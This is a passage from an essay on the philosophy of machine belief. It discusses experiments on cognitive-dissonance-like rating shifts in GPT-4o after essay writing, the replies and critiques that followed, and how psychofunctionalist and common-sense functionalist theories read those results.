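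In the first study, which used 50 essays of each kind, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay. The second study tested the effect of choice in 900 trials. In half of them, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. Experimenters often say this to human participants, whose attitudes usually change much more if they think they had a choice.

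The average ratings were as follows, in standard deviations above or below the overall average:

| Essay | Without a choice | With a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the control essays, writing in favour of Putin raised the rating by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one. Writing against him lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and 1.09 with one. Offering a choice made both shifts about a third larger. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality didn't explain the increase.

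Lehr and colleagues describe the result as a functional analogue of human selfhood, because in people the effect of choice seems to require a sense of oneself as the person who chose. But about three-quarters of the shift also occurred without a choice, which they say is atypical of people. They suggest that this part may be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely.

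They also report that the effects were far larger than those in human experiments, but this comparison is misleading. Their measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by the variation within each group. In a human experiment, that variation includes differences between people, whereas here it includes only differences between runs of a single model. A modest change on a seven-point scale can therefore produce a very large effect size.

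Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window isn't a rival explanation, since a prompt can only affect a model through its context. They point out that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can have large and surprising effects, and the sentence offering a choice may be one such feature. They also showed that an essay changed GPT-4o's ratings whether or not the model had written it. In people, dissonance depends on doing something that conflicts with one's beliefs, so merely reading someone else's essay shouldn't produce it.

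In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offer new data against the evidence about authorship. Even if that evidence holds, it could explain the shift that occurs without a choice but leave the additional third unexplained.

Models' opinions are easier to change on some subjects than on others. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested four models on 12 claims from health science, varying the authority of a source and the quality of its evidence. Some models were much easier to persuade than others, but clearly false claims persuaded almost none of them. Although these tests examined persuasion by others rather than the effects of choice, they suggest that Lehr and colleagues might have found a smaller shift if they had asked about a plain matter of fact.

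### Telling imitation from dissonance

GPT-4o's only record of having written an essay is the text in its context, which researchers can fabricate. They could put the same essay into many conversations and vary only whether the model or someone else appears to have written it, and whether the writer had a choice. If the effect depends on something like a self, choice should matter mainly when the essay appears to be the model's own. Choice should matter just as much for someone else's essay if the wording of the offer only changes the tone of the conversation.

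Even a positive result could be imitation, because human writing is full of people defending their choices. Some critics would therefore dismiss it, saying that the model is only predicting words. Hussain, Mata and Wulff reply in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that calling a model "just" a predictor doesn't identify the capacity it lacks. A psychofunctionalist can identify one here, because the human law includes an intermediate step in which conflict causes discomfort and the discomfort causes the change of belief.

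Researchers could look for an internal state that appears when a model's essay conflicts with its earlier opinion, then suppress that state by altering the activations. If the model's rating still shifted, the model would be producing the human result in some other way. If the shift disappeared, the state would fill part of the human role. A functionalist has no reason to disqualify the state because the model acquired it by learning to imitate people. Whether the state felt unpleasant would be a separate question, and would matter if the law requires real discomfort.

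The patients with amnesia suggest a simpler test, which is whether a change lasts when its cause can't be recalled. Their new rankings lasted even though they couldn't form explicit memories of the choice that changed them. GPT-4o's weights don't change when it writes an essay, so it will rate Putin as it did before in a new conversation that contains no trace of the essay. Lehr and colleagues therefore found that an essay affects the answers that follow it, not that it causes the lasting change in a stored belief that the laws of dissonance describe.

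### When a human effect is missing

By a strict psychofunctionalist standard, current models don't have beliefs, whatever tests of dissonance show. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, beliefs grow stronger when left alone and become more accessible with use, and fixed weights do neither. Smallville's notes become easier to retrieve after each use, but their retrieval scores fall when they are left alone.

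A more lenient psychofunctionalist could require only most of the laws to hold, as Lewis did with platitudes, but she would also have to decide how precisely to state them. "Memories that share a cue compete with one another" is true of people and of the models that Chattaraj and Raj tested. The more precise statement "new learning disrupts old more than old disrupts new" is usually true of people but false of all 39 models. Psychofunctionalists therefore still have to choose between coarse and fine roles, and psychology alone doesn't settle the choice, since both statements are good psychology.

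She could also say that a missing effect is evidence only against the model having *human* beliefs, since a model's states, like a Martian's, might follow laws of their own. Somebody would then have to discover those laws. The log-linear decline that Wang and Sun found might be an early example of one.

A common-sense functionalist doesn't think any of these effects is required. A woman who felt no discomfort on learning that she was wrong, and simply changed her mind, would violate the laws of dissonance, but she would still seem to have beliefs and even to be an unusually good believer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wouldn't give this intuition much weight, because they expect everyday judgments about who believes what to be wrong in many cases. But that is a reason to distrust such judgments about difficult cases, and hers doesn't seem difficult.

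Some of the experimental results matter to the common-sense idea of belief, though not because of how they compare with human psychology. We ordinarily expect believers to update when they are told that something has changed. A model fails to do this if it goes back to an old address for the museum after a user has corrected it many times. Accuracy was about 94% with three values per category, so this is mainly a problem for long records with many changes, and less of one for ordinary conversations.

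The same result can support opposite conclusions under the two theories. GPT-4o's rating of Putin shifted because of an essay it had written and been told to ignore. For a psychofunctionalist, this is slight evidence that the model has beliefs, because people's attitudes shift in a similar way. For a common-sense functionalist, it is some evidence that the model had no settled opinion of Putin. If OpenAI trained a model to give the same rating whatever it had just written, the model would become less like a believer by psychofunctionalist standards and more like one by common-sense functionalist standards.
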